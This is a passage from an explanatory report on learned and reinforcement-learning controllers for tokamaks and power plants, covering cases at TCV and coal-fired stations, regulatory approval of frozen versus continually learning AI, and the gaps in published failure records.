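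This approach could work partly because the archive included failures: research tokamaks have had many tearing modes, so the model had examples from both sides of the limit. The same method would not have worked with the operators' log of the example plant, which has no record of high power in Hot.

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, combined physical equations with a neural network, which reduced the data they needed. They fitted the model to 311 past plasma shots, only five of which were in the high-performance range that mattered most to them. They then used reinforcement learning inside the model to design ways to shut the plasma down without triggering instabilities, and these improved on earlier shutdowns when the team tried them on TCV. The planned sequence was ready before each shot,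 so engineers could inspect it.

In *DeepThermal*, one example from ordinary industry, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) used offline reinforcement learning to improve combustion in coal-fired power stations. They fitted a simulator to historical operating data and trained a policy on a mixture of real records and filtered simulated ones. They reported using the system in four large power stations in China, with better combustion efficiency. The method is model-based and was trained entirely offline, much like the methods that penalise or discard uncertain predictions.

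Coal-fired power stations suit this approach because their operators constantly adjust fuel and air, so the logs contain some variation. A learner can also improve combustion efficiency without going near the limits where the plant would shut down. A log with less variation may not be enough, as the data-centre cooling project showed.

### Approval of systems that keep learning

Regulators find it easier to approve a fixed controller because the version they examine is the one that will run. A controller that learns in service may behave differently the following week, so the original tests may no longer apply.

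The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. It excludes systems that learn in operation and defers reinforcement learning to later guidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The reinforcement learning controllers on the TCV and DIII-D tokamaks would count as learned AI under this distinction, but the European guidance would not yet cover their training method.

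Medical regulation offers a way to update a model after approval. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn: changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

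A plan of this kind could suit a learning controller with a proven range of safe settings. For the reactor, a regulator could approve the whole range of gains certified by robust design, from about −3.3 to −0.5, for use while the heater stays within its limits. The controller could then adjust its gain within that range as new data arrived. Specifying a safe range in advance is much harder for a neural network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

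Another option is to keep the learner separate from the safety system. Idaho National Laboratory says that the Purdue demonstration fits the requirements of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission because the learned controller operated alongside the reactor's safety controls and did not replace them. That is the laboratory's own interpretation, and it concerns one experiment on a low-power reactor. But the argument is strong, because a fixed protection system can be tested and approved even if the learned controller changes.

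### Missing failures

Published cases are a poor guide to how often these methods fail. Researchers have more reason to write up a controller that worked than one they abandoned, and companies may have commercial or legal reasons to keep accidents private. Rothstein and colleagues present their five experiments as a selection of successful ones. Subbotin and colleagues are more informative than most because they report the drift towards the wall as well as the improved result.

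The sample sizes are also small. Subbotin and colleagues based their accuracy statistics on 11 plasma shots. Even if a controller got through 11 independent shots without losing the plasma, the chance of losing it on any one shot could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

Successful shots on a research machine also don't show what a failure would do in a power station. If a controller loses the plasma in a small tokamak, the team can usually repair any damage and try again. A useful safety record would include every attempt and how often an operator, a command limit or a protection system had to intervene. Without those figures, an engineer can't tell whether the learned controller was safe or the protection around it prevented accidents.
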